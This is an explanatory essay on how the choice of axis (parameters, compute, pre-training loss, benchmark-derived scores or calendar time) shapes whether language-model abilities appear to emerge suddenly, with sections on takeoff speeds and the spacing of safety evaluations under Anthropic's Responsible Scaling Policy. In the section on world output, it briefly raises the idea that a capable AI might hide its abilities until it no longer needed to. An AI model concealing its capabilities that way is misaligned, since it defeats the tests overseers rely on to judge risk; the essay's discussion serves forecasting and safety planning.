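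Wei is right that the sharp rise in arithmetic scores still appears on a linear axis. On three-digit subtraction, each extra billion parameters added about 0.1 percentage points between the 2.7-billion and 6.7-billion models, 1.3 points between 6.7 billion and 13 billion, and 0.5 points after that. Smith's example would have a constant slope. A power law fitted to the six smallest models doesn't match the scores either. It predicts 1.9% at 13 billion parameters and 16% at 175 billion, but the actual scores were 9.2% and 94%.

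Another check is whether the threshold moves when the plotted range changes. With all eight models included, performance on three-digit subtraction completes a tenth of its rise at about 13 billion parameters. Without the largest model, that point falls to about 5 billion. In Smith's example, the same change would move it from 17.5 billion to 1.3 billion. The plotted range therefore affects where the threshold appears, but much less than it would if the axis alone produced the threshold.

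One result partly supports Smith's side of the argument. In *There are no “emergent abilities” in LLMs*, Carter (2023) fitted an exponential curve to the six smallest GPT-3 models' scores on the survey's arithmetic task. The curve predicted 5.43% for the 13-billion-parameter model, which scored 7.1%. That is a decent forecast across the gap Wei had called unpredictable, but Carter had seen the later scores before choosing the formula. The curve also can't be extended much further. Even if it only doubled between 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters, it would pass 100% at about 40 billion.

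Carter also suggests that the relationship may be linear, since a straight line seems to fit all eight models. But seven of them lie in the leftmost 7% of a linear axis, so the line effectively connects a cluster near zero to one distant point, and almost any set of rising scores would look linear. The smaller models also give a very poor estimate of the slope. For three-digit subtraction, adding the 13-billion-parameter model to the fit changes the linear forecast at 175 billion parameters from 27% to 113%.

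The rise doesn't seem to come from memorised answers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that a search of the training data found matches for only 17 of 2,000 three-digit addition problems and 2 of 2,000 subtraction problems. The model's mistakes, such as failing to carry a one, also suggest that it was calculating. But the height of the curve depends on the prompt. On three-digit subtraction, the largest model scored 48% without solved examples and 94% with them.

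### Why parameters are a weaker axis

Smith and Carter plotted performance against parameters instead of compute. The choice makes no difference for GPT-3, but it matters a great deal for Gopher and Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained differently.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.46 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.63 × 10^23 |

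Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but trained on about four times as much text, so the two models used nearly the same compute. Both score well above chance on MMLU, while the 7-billion-parameter model in each family scores around chance. The threshold for scoring above chance therefore seems to be at or below 70 billion parameters for the Chinchilla family and could be as high as 280 billion for the Gopher family. Plotting scores against compute instead puts the two large models at nearly the same position on the horizontal axis.

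Plotting against parameters instead of compute can reverse which model family appears to improve more steeply. From the 7-billion-parameter model to the largest in each family, parameters increase by 1.0 orders of magnitude for Chinchilla and 1.6 for Gopher. Compute increases by 1.6 orders of magnitude for Gopher but 1.8 for Chinchilla, because Chinchilla's larger model also trained on much more text. On the parameter plot, Chinchilla therefore appears to go from chance to competence over a much smaller increase in scale than Gopher, although it took a larger increase in compute.

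Mixture-of-experts models weaken the link further. These models contain many groups of parameters, called experts, and use only some of them on each token. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* points out that they have more parameters for a given amount of compute than dense models, which use all of their parameters on every token. A model that has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion on each token needs about as much compute per token as a dense model with 50 billion, although it is 20 times as far along a linear parameter axis. In the formula C ≈ 6ND, N has to be the number of parameters such a model uses on each token.

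Parameter counts are useful for some questions, such as whether a model is big enough to store a body of facts. Training compute is the better measure of how much a developer put into a model, but it doesn't reflect the quality of the data or the model's design, which may be why PaLM could outperform models trained with more compute.

### A separate argument about the vertical axis

Smith's objection is easy to confuse with one in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo. That paper keeps the models on a log axis and changes how it scores their answers. Changing the metric moves points up or down instead of sideways, so either argument can be right or wrong regardless of the other.

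Suppose a model has probability p of getting each token of an answer right, and that a correct answer needs n tokens. If errors are independent, which the paper admits is only an approximation, then

exact-match accuracy = p^n,
expected number of wrong tokens = n(1 − p).

For a five-token answer, raising per-token accuracy p from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.95 increases exact-match accuracy from 3% to 33% and then 77%. The expected number of wrong tokens falls from 2.5 to 1 and then 0.25. Exact-match accuracy rises much more steeply than p, as in the Stanford lecture's example, and the rise is steeper for longer answers.

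Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the choice of metric could explain sharp gains by GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy rose sharply, but performance improved smoothly when they instead measured token edit distance, the number of token changes needed to correct an answer. When they generated more test problems, they found that even the smaller models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence. They also produced new, apparently emergent abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough metric. They argue that the reported examples may well come from how researchers measured them, but they don't claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

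Wei replies that exact answers are often what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and partial credit for 37 is of little use. He agrees that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it could predict the abrupt one, but in 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. He adds that some tasks still show a sharp bend under smoother metrics. For example, when models transcribe English into the phonetic alphabet, the loss on the correct answers also falls suddenly.

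GPT-3's published scores allow a rough check. If a three-digit subtraction requires three correct digits, the cube root of a model's accuracy estimates its success on each digit. By this measure, the model with 2.7 billion parameters gets 19% of digits right, the one with 6.7 billion gets 22%, the one with 13 billion gets 45%, and the largest gets 98%. This curve is much less abrupt than the accuracy curve, but success per digit still doubles between 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The calculation is crude because some answers have fewer digits and GPT-3 doesn't process numbers one digit at a time. Still, it suggests that the metric accounts for much of the sharpness on this task, but perhaps not all.

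### Predicting a threshold from smaller models

Compute is a useful axis for forecasting only if researchers can predict a rise while overall scores are still flat. Wu and Lo note that most earlier attempts fitted an S-shaped curve to data that already included models past the threshold. They try to predict the rise without those models.

Their method depends on a pattern that doesn't show up in average scores. They tested 56 language models on the 14,042 questions in MMLU and sorted the questions by how poorly the smaller models did on them. As compute increased, performance on easy questions rose, fell, and then rose again, while performance on hard questions fell and then rose. The two patterns roughly cancelled out among the smaller models, so the overall score stayed flat. It began to rise sharply at about the point where performance on the easy questions started rising again.

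One of the hard questions asks where heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Models trained with less than about 3 × 10^22 FLOP gave the correct option an average probability of 18%, and gave 29% to an option that would have been correct without the word "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation can do worse than one that guesses.

Wu and Lo call their forecasting procedure Slice-and-Sandwich. It works as follows.

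1. Take only the models below the threshold, and give each question a difficulty score based on how much probability those models assigned to the right answer.
2. Divide the questions into three equal groups by difficulty.
3. Fit one polynomial in log compute to performance on the easiest group and another to the hardest, and extend both past the threshold.
4. Average the two forecasts, then convert the result into accuracy using the relationship between the two measures among the small models.

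They tried it on MMLU, arithmetic and Persian question-answering, and report that it captured the steep rise well on all three. This is better evidence for predictability than Carter's curve, because the procedure uses information from the flat stretch that a plot of average accuracy doesn't show.

The method can't yet provide early warning, because Wu and Lo identified each threshold by hand from a plot that included models beyond it. A forecaster with only the smaller models would have to decide without that plot whether a rise was about to begin or was still several orders of magnitude away. The forecast also depends on the input axis, because a polynomial in log compute is a different formula from a polynomial in raw compute, and the small models may not show which is right. The tests stop at around 10^24 FLOP, roughly a five-hundredth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

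## The case for pre-training loss and shared capability scores

Meta's LLaMA-13B outscores GPT-3 on MMLU with about a thirteenth of the parameters and a quarter of the training compute. Meta trained it on more text and filtered that text better. A compute axis places GPT-3 further to the right, even though it scores lower. Some researchers therefore prefer an axis that measures what a model has learned, using either pre-training loss or a single score derived from many benchmarks. With a good enough measure, models of different sizes and training lengths should fall on one curve.

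### A threshold in loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with the same architecture, the same mix of English and Chinese text, and the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The researchers saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens, which gives roughly 60 to 70 points per model. They also trained 28 smaller runs from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens.

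On each of 12 datasets, models with the same pre-training loss had about the same score, regardless of their size or how long they had trained. The datasets, half in English and half in Chinese, covered trivia, common sense, reading comprehension, pronoun resolution, exams and maths word problems.

On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then climbed gradually. Those four were MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, the maths problems in GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. The shared threshold is surprising because the tasks differ in language and format. Du and colleagues suspect that difficulty separates the two groups, since scores on a reading test in much the same format as MMLU improved from the start. The 28 smaller runs all stayed near chance on the four harder datasets, so the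 evidence for the rise comes from just three training runs.

They propose redefining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. With chance performance set to zero, the score is

f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise,

where η is the threshold and f rises as the loss L falls.

"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" tests whether the choice of metric created the threshold, as Schaeffer and colleagues would suggest, by rescoring MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The probability that a model gave to the right option also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options, so lower is better, did improve before the threshold. But it can improve without a model learning anything about the questions,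 since always putting 100% on option A scores 1.5 and always putting 25% on each option scores 0.75. No model beat 0.75 before the threshold.

This is a good reply for multiple-choice exams. A model can give more probability to both the right and the wrong answers, which improves a smooth measure without making the model better at choosing between them. The maths problems are a weaker case because the researchers counted only exact answers.

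### A score from many benchmarks

Ruan and colleagues built their axis from 77 models' scores on eight standard benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and a programming test. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for the most variation between models. The first combination is roughly an overall average and accounts for nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasises maths and coding, and the third emphasises mostly programming. Together, the three account for about 97% of the variation.

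Their model has two steps. For a model in family f with training compute C, the capability score S is

S = θ_f · log C + ν_f,

and its accuracy p on some other task follows

log(p / (1 − p)) = β · S + b.

The constants θ_f and ν_f vary by family, while β and b vary by task, so families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. S and β each have three components, one for each combination of benchmarks. Within a family, the first component of S rose almost linearly with log compute (R² above 0.9).

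Models can differ greatly in how efficiently they use training compute. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, was trained with 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP and scored 31% on MMLU. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-4B was trained with less than a sixth as much compute and scored 57%.

Ruan and colleagues tested whether the score could forecast emergent abilities. They fitted their curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and predicted the performance of the other 30. The tasks were three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter of that amount because too many models under the original limit were already close to perfect.

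The forecasts often predicted accurately where performance would rise, using results from models that scored only slightly above chance. The method also predicted GPT-4's results on two agent benchmarks from weaker models' results, without using GPT-4's training compute. It was less accurate on transliterating English into the phonetic alphabet, where it predicted the general rise but not its exact course.

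### Why one axis keeps the threshold and the other smooths it

The two teams mostly looked at different tasks, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether emergent abilities are smooth. Ruan and colleagues build their axis partly from MMLU and GSM8K, which have thresholds in Du and colleagues' data. Weak models score at chance on both benchmarks in Ruan and colleagues' data too, but the combined score still separates those models because it includes easier benchmarks that distinguish them.

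The bend that Du and colleagues found, where a flat line begins to climb, also resembles the bottom of an S-curve, which is nearly flat. When a logistic curve has completed 1% of its climb from 25% to 100% on MMLU, accuracy is 0.75 points above chance. With 14,042 questions, the standard error is about 0.37 points, so this difference is barely detectable. The curve then needs a bit more than half a transition width to complete 10% of its climb. A plot of accuracy could therefore easily appear to show a threshold even if the underlying curve doesn't have one.

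The number and spacing of the models also matter. Du and colleagues have many closely spaced points from a few runs on one body of text, which makes a bend easy to see. Ruan and colleagues have models from many developers, with more scatter. They fit a formula that is smooth by construction, so a good fit shows that the data are compatible with a smooth curve but doesn't rule out a bend.

The two teams' horizontal axes differ more than their vertical axes. Loss is a single measured number, whereas Ruan and colleagues combine three components and choose new weights for each task, which makes a smooth fit easier to find. The vertical axis probably isn't the explanation, since both teams used accuracy and the exam thresholds still appeared under continuous scoring.

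Their claims about forecasting are also compatible. Du and colleagues say that results from models above the threshold loss can't be used to predict performance below it, and Ruan and colleagues' forecasts rely on at least a few models whose performance has begun to improve.

### Converting loss into compute

Once it includes a floor that no model can get below, the power law for loss converts a loss axis into a compute axis:

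L = E + aC^(−α),

where E is the floor. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fits this relationship to data from DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments, with α fixed at 1/6, and gets E = 1.76 and a = 1710. The fit is very close (R² = 0.9995), although it uses only seven points.

With that exponent, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 32% of the remaining gap between the loss and the floor. To go from a loss of L₁ to a loss of L₂, a developer has to multiply compute by

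((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^6.

The table applies this to equal steps in loss, and gives the time each step would take if compute grew fivefold a year.

| Fall in loss | Required increase in compute | Years at 5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 to 2.2 | 3.4x | 0.8 |
| 2.2 to 2.1 | 4.7x | 1.0 |
| 2.1 to 2.0 | 8.1x | 1.3 |
| 2.0 to 1.9 | 25x | 2.0 |
| 1.9 to 1.8 | 1,800x | 4.7 |

Suppose two skills each rise from 10% to 90% as loss falls by 0.1, the first between losses of 2.2 and 2.1 and the second between 1.9 and 1.8. The two curves look equally steep when plotted against loss. But the first rise takes a year and less than a tenfold increase in compute, while the second takes nearly five years and more than a thousandfold increase. A skill that rises steeply against loss can therefore rise slowly against compute, and this effect gets stronger as loss approaches its floor.

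The figures near the floor are sensitive to the estimate of E. If E were 1.71 instead of 1.76, the last step would need 89 times as much compute, not 1,800 times. That step is also a long extrapolation, because it ends at about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, twelve times Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute.

Researchers have had trouble estimating these constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that one of the loss formulas in DeepMind's original paper didn't fit its own data. The confidence intervals DeepMind reported were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, but DeepMind probably ran fewer than 500.

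Published exponents vary too. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) gives 0.155 to 0.178 for Chinchilla and 0.057 for an earlier OpenAI study, and attributes most of the gap to the earlier study's smaller models, method of counting compute and choice of formula. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) gets about 0.11 on a collection of educational web pages. With that exponent and the same floor, lowering the loss from 2.1 to 2.0 would take 24 times as much compute instead of 8. Under any of these exponents, each equal reduction in loss takes more compute than the last, but the conversion is too uncertain to give precise dates.

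### Tokenizers and training text

Du and colleagues' threshold of 2.2 can't be looked up in the table above, because their models and Chinchilla used different text and different tokenizers. Loss is an average per token, and average token length depends on the tokenizer. If a model has a loss of 2.2 with tokens that average four bytes, an equally good model with five-byte tokens would have a loss of 2.75.

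Measuring loss per byte mostly solves this problem. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) used this measure for more than 6,000 saved copies of models and compared each one's loss on ordinary text with its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Changing the tokenizer had little effect on the relationship between the two losses, as did even replacing the usual transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture.

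Changing the training text shifted the relationship substantially. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared models by their loss on a shared public text, as Du and colleagues had suggested, and still found the shift. Two models can predict the same web pages equally well but score differently on an exam because one trained on more relevant material. Loss is therefore a good axis for comparing models trained on the same data, but it is risky for comparing models from different laboratories.

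### What later training changes

Modern reasoning models go through training after pre-training, often reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards correct answers. This training can greatly improve a model's reasoning without a matching fall in its pre-training loss.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied the link in chess, where it was practical to vary both pre-training and RL. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then used RL on chess puzzles. Among models with equal RL compute, pre-training loss predicted the final puzzle score with a rank correlation of 0.93 at the lowest level of RL compute and 0.99 at the highest.

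But their formula for the final score R needs a second term:

R = f(L) + g(N, D) · log₁₀(C_RL / C_ref).

C_RL is the compute spent on RL, C_ref is a fixed reference amount, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. This gain was larger for models pre-trained on more tokens. A plot of score against pre-training loss alone can therefore show two models with the same loss but different scores.

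This matters more as RL budgets grow. For the 20-million-parameter chess model, the best share of compute to spend on RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget increased. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a billion-parameter maths model. However, all 14 of its starting points came from one pre-training run, in which loss fell as the token count rose, so the experiment can't separate the effect of loss from that of token count.

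Other experiments have found that lower loss can accompany worse reasoning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares billion-parameter models trained with different strengths of weight decay, which keeps parameter values small. The model with the lowest loss, 2.61, did noticeably worse after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks than models with losses of 2.62 and 2.71. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), mixing ordinary pre-training text into RL lowered the loss on held-out text in all eight configurations, but it usually lowered reasoning scores too.

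The order of training stages matters as well. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that adding an intermediate stage before RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on hard, unfamiliar problems, with the same compute.

These experiments all used small models. They suggest that loss remains a useful predictor when the later training is the same, but that it can't be the only axis for reasoning models whose developers trained them differently.

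### Explaining benchmark scores with benchmark scores

An axis built from benchmarks avoids this difficulty because researchers can measure the scores after all training is finished. Results on the task itself can also be informative. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds that models that succeed more often within a fixed number of attempts before RL generally also do so after RL.

Using a shared capability score as the input axis is partly circular. If the benchmarks behind the score require the same skills as the task on the vertical axis, the score and task performance will rise together almost automatically. To avoid this, Ruan and colleagues removed GSM8K from the axis when they predicted arithmetic. Their other forecasts could still have failed, so the successful predictions for later models show that abilities do move together.

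Those predictions are conditional, though. They estimate how well a model will do on Persian questions if it reaches a certain score on other tests, but not when it will reach that score or what it will cost. The axis also shares a weakness of effective compute. If a new training method raised a model's results on all of these tests overnight, the model would move right as well as up and still appear on trend. The same leap would be hidden if the input axis were the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also combines many benchmarks into one score. Loss has a milder form of the problem because it also measures performance, but predicting web pages is at least a different task from passing an exam.

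To learn whether progress is sudden in compute, an analyst needs the first step of Ruan and colleagues' model, which links compute to capability separately for each model family. Forecasts from this step are less dependable. Predicting performance on emergent tasks from compute within a single family typically required at least five models, and for each of the two families tested, the forecast was accurate on one task and poor on another.

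## The case for calendar time

People can't use a forecast that ties one ability to another to work out how long they have to prepare, and preparing takes months or years. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from AI, in September 2023 and the second version 13 months later. If the training compute of frontier language models grows fivefold a year, it increases between five- and sixfold in that time.

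Governments are often slower still. In a published debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects a sudden transition, points out that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time before patients get it. An AI that designed one in an hour would hardly get it to them any sooner.

If the first clear sign of a dangerous ability appears W orders of magnitude of effective compute before the danger itself, people have W / g years to respond, where g is again the annual growth in orders of magnitude. A safeguard that takes R years to build will be ready in time only if R is no more than W / g. This comparison has to be in years because R is the same whether the growth came from chips, spending or better algorithms.

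We need to know how much time separates events, as well as their order. Yudkowsky says that before the first nuclear reactor in Chicago went critical, there was a pile that was almost critical, but only an hour earlier. The weaker version came first, as Christiano expects with AI, but an hour's warning is of little use.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains what people could do with more time. If AI advances gradually, researchers can test systems slightly below human level, see how they respond, and get governments' support. If it advances suddenly, researchers need their safety methods ready before the system exists, without trial and error.

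### Doubling times of world output

Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff uses only dates and the size of the world economy. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) takes it from his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. In a slow takeoff, world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins, and an eight-year doubling before its first two-year doubling begins. World output now doubles about every 25 years, so even a slow takeoff would be extremely fast by ordinary standards. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten.

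A perfectly smooth curve can meet this definition. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the quantity gets bigger. In the simplest case the growth rate is proportional to output, Y, which gives

dY/dt = aY², so Y = 1 / (a(T − t)),

where a is a constant and T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. Each doubling of Y halves the time left until T, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doublings might take 8, 4, 2 and then 1 years. Someone who waited for a complete four-year doubling before acting would have only two years left before the one-year doubling began.

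If the growth rate is instead proportional to Y^b, each doubling is shorter than the last by a factor of 2^b. Christiano's condition holds if b is at most 2. Above that, the takeoff counts as fast even though the curve has no jump.

*Modelling Continuous Progress* describes hyperbolic growth as "continuous, but fast" because it follows a single trend, though the Industrial Revolution still looks sudden on a plot covering thousands of years. The essay also simulates how self-improving AI would affect an economy that starts with a doubling time of about 23 years. If the AI gradually gets better at improving itself, the economy doubles in 9 years, then 4, then about 1. If the ability to self-improve switches on all at once, the economy has two 23-year doublings followed by one of about a year. The essay calls applying the model to the real economy "irresponsible", and these parameters were only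 the second set its author tried. The simulation shows that continuous progress can produce Christiano's slow takeoff, but it is little evidence of how likely that is.

AI Impacts checked whether world output had ever broken the four-to-one rule. It found one fairly clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in 1,000 years without having previously doubled in 4,000 years or less. In another probable case, which began around the time of the first farming, output doubled over 6,000 years with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. The Industrial Revolution wasn't a fast takeoff by this test.

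The historical data are poor, though, and researchers disagree about which curve they follow. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy, as the simple hyperbola requires. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* argues that this kind of model probably overstates how much innovation drove growth before modern times, and sees less reason to expect a future explosion. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* replies that accelerating growth is a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the past.

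World output may also be a poor source of early warning. Yudkowsky expects it to stay on trend until AI abruptly ends the world, partly because regulation would keep weaker systems out of much of the economy. A capable system might also hide its abilities until it no longer needed to.

Even without regulation or deception, a growing AI sector could be too small to notice until very late, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out. Suppose AI accounts for 0.1% of world output and the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year. If AI output triples every year, world output more than doubles in the four years before its first one-year doubling begins, and the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output quadruples every year, world output grows by only 67% over those four years, and the takeoff counts as fast. AI grows at a steady rate in both cases. This is a good reason to plot something other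 than world output on the vertical axis, but someone who has to respond would still need dates on the horizontal axis.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts also uses dates to measure departures from a trend. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a metric that was at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. A new invention now takes it to 800.

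1. Decide what the earlier trend was, including its shape, when it began and its rate. Here it is a straight line that rises by 2 a year.
2. Find the progress since the last data point, which is 800 − 600 = 200.
3. Convert that progress into years at the old rate: 200 / 2 = 100 years.
4. Subtract the years that actually passed: 100 − 5 = 95.

The invention is therefore a 95-year discontinuity. AI Impacts reports any discontinuity of at least ten years and calls it large if it reaches a hundred. It calls a discontinuity robust if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

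The size depends on the shape chosen in the first step. If the metric was growing exponentially, a rise of 2 on 600 is a growth rate of a third of a percent a year. To reach 800, it would need

ln(800/600) / ln(602/600) ≈ 86 years.

Subtracting the five years that passed leaves 81 years. AI Impacts assumes a linear or exponential trend unless the data very clearly follow something else, and leans towards exponential in ambiguous cases.

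The choice of curve matters much more for the *Great Eastern*, a giant British steamship of the 1850s. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) uses the size of Royal Navy ships as a stand-in for ships in general. It estimates that the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, one of the largest jumps in its collection, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which is barely enough to report.

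AI Impacts examined 38 trends, from bridge spans to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twenty had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a hundred years or more. Only ten events produced a large, robust discontinuity. The researchers picked technologies that people had suggested as likely examples, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate.

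Neither of the two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, had a discontinuity of ten years. This is weaker evidence for gradual progress in AI than it sounds, because ten years is a very high threshold in such a fast-moving field. At fivefold annual growth, training compute increases roughly ten-million-fold in ten years. A new method worth a thousandfold increase in compute would be only about four years ahead of trend, so it would not appear in the results.

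Because of the subtraction in the last step, catching up after stagnation doesn't count as a discontinuity. If the metric in the example had stayed at 600 for a century and then jumped to 800, people alive at the time might have found the jump sudden, but its discontinuity would be zero because a hundred years of progress would have taken a hundred years.

AI Impacts doesn't adjust for changes in spending either. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but they followed the Manhattan Project, which cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A cheap, lucky discovery with the same effect would have had the same score. This approach is reasonable for measuring how much notice people had, but less helpful for judging whether a similar leap could happen without a similar surge in spending.

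### How release dates create jumps

AI systems become public on particular days, so a curve of the best available system's capability over time rises in steps even if the underlying progress is smooth. The size of each step depends on which releases the analyst includes.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. They score 125.8 and 150.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so someone who used only these two models would have seen a single jump of 24.2 points. But eleven other models set new records in between, which divides the jump into twelve steps that average two points each, with the largest at 6.1.

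Over the whole period, the record rose by about 10 points a year, so the largest step equaled about seven months of average progress. The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 equaled two years and five months of average progress, which is exactly how long it took. With that average as the trend, the discontinuity is zero by AI Impacts' calculation, even though the user who skipped every model in between was surprised.

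A developer can also create a step by holding a model back. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model every six months, each five points better than the last. If it delays one release by six months, two models come out on the same day and the public record rises by ten points after a year without change. A plot against training completion dates would show two five-point steps six months apart. Release dates show when the public could first use the models, but the laboratory's own staff could be exposed to a new model's risks months earlier.

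Requirements that a system must meet before it counts can have the same effect as a release date. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, was 351 years ahead of the trend in how fast a military payload could cross the Atlantic. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but that progress didn't count towards the trend until one could fly far enough to cross the ocean. A plot of aircraft speed would have given some warning. Similarly, an AI system may improve for years at the separate parts of a job and seem to arrive suddenly when it can do the whole job.

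### How far apart to space safety tests

A developer that wants to detect a dangerous ability early has to decide how often to test for it. An interval set in months is easy to compare with the time people need to respond, although multiples of effective compute are a better guide to how much the models may have changed.

Anthropic's original policy used both calendar time and compute, with a three-month interval between evaluations and a buffer of six times effective compute. A commenter on *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* tentatively interpreted the buffer as the gap between the level that triggers an alarm in testing and the level that is actually dangerous.

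In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had missed the three-month deadline by three days and said the extra time had produced better tests. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. According to a discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the second version of the policy required a full assessment once six months had passed or effective compute had grown more than fourfold. One commenter objected that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether it had reached either limit, and wanted a firm commitment to a full assessment every six months.

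How well these rules work depends on how fast effective compute grows. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. If progress were twice as fast, two years' growth would happen in one, an 81-fold increase. The table compares these two rates with fivefold growth, the rate from training compute alone. The last two columns assume that a model passes the alarm level just after a test, so nobody finds out until the next one, and that the danger begins after another sixfold increase in effective compute.

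| Growth in effective compute | Months to grow fourfold | Months to grow sixfold | Notice left with tests every 3 months | Notice left with tests every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | 10.3 | 13.4 | 10.4 months | 7.4 months |
| 9x a year | 7.6 | 9.8 | 6.8 months | 3.8 months |
| 81x a year | 3.8 | 4.9 | 1.9 months | None |

At ninefold growth, the six-month limit comes before the fourfold limit. At 81-fold growth, the fourfold limit comes first and would trigger a test after 3.8 months. But the developer would then have only about a month to finish the test and put new safeguards in place before the danger began. A rule based on compute makes the developer test more often as progress speeds up, but it doesn't give people more time to respond.

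A limit in months also covers improvements that effective compute can miss, such as better prompting and tools, which can make a finished model more capable without further training. Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, although it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. A limit in months is also easier to check, because effective compute requires an estimate of how much algorithms have improved.

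The sixfold buffer was hard to apply. Anthropic said that its tests in one domain hadn't been designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict one with confidence. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. But if an ability rose steeply against compute, tests could fail to show that a model was less than sixfold away from danger.

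More recent versions rely less on effective compute for timing. Version 3.0, from February 2026, committed Anthropic to publishing a risk report on its models every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had also promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than that one.

Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, defines one of its danger thresholds in calendar time. Anthropic will consider AI research to have dramatically accelerated if AI capabilities make as much progress in one year as they would otherwise make in two, and if automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic compares the new pace both with the pace it would have expected and with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. An earlier revision clarified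 that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't meet this threshold, since doubling an input doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

### When the inputs behind a trend change

The main objection to a date axis is that a trend in time can break when the inputs behind it change.

Yudkowsky makes this argument about Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which he takes to happen every 18 months. In an imagined exchange with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, he asks what would happen if the researchers were minds running a million times as fast as humans. They would do 18 months of thinking in about 47 seconds, so there would be no reason to expect the next doubling to take another 18 months. Astral Codex Ten notes that experiments and factories would still take time, so the doubling would take longer than 47 seconds, but no one could predict how much longer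 from the old trend.

Trends can also break by slowing down. Slate Star Codex's *1960* describes the work of Heinz von Foerster, a physicist who studied human population growth in the 1950s. His equations matched past data very closely and, when extended, predicted that the world would end on November 13, 2026. The equations held while more output fed more people, who had more ideas and produced more output. That loop weakened as people in richer countries had fewer children, and population growth slowed, a change no one could have predicted from the dates alone.

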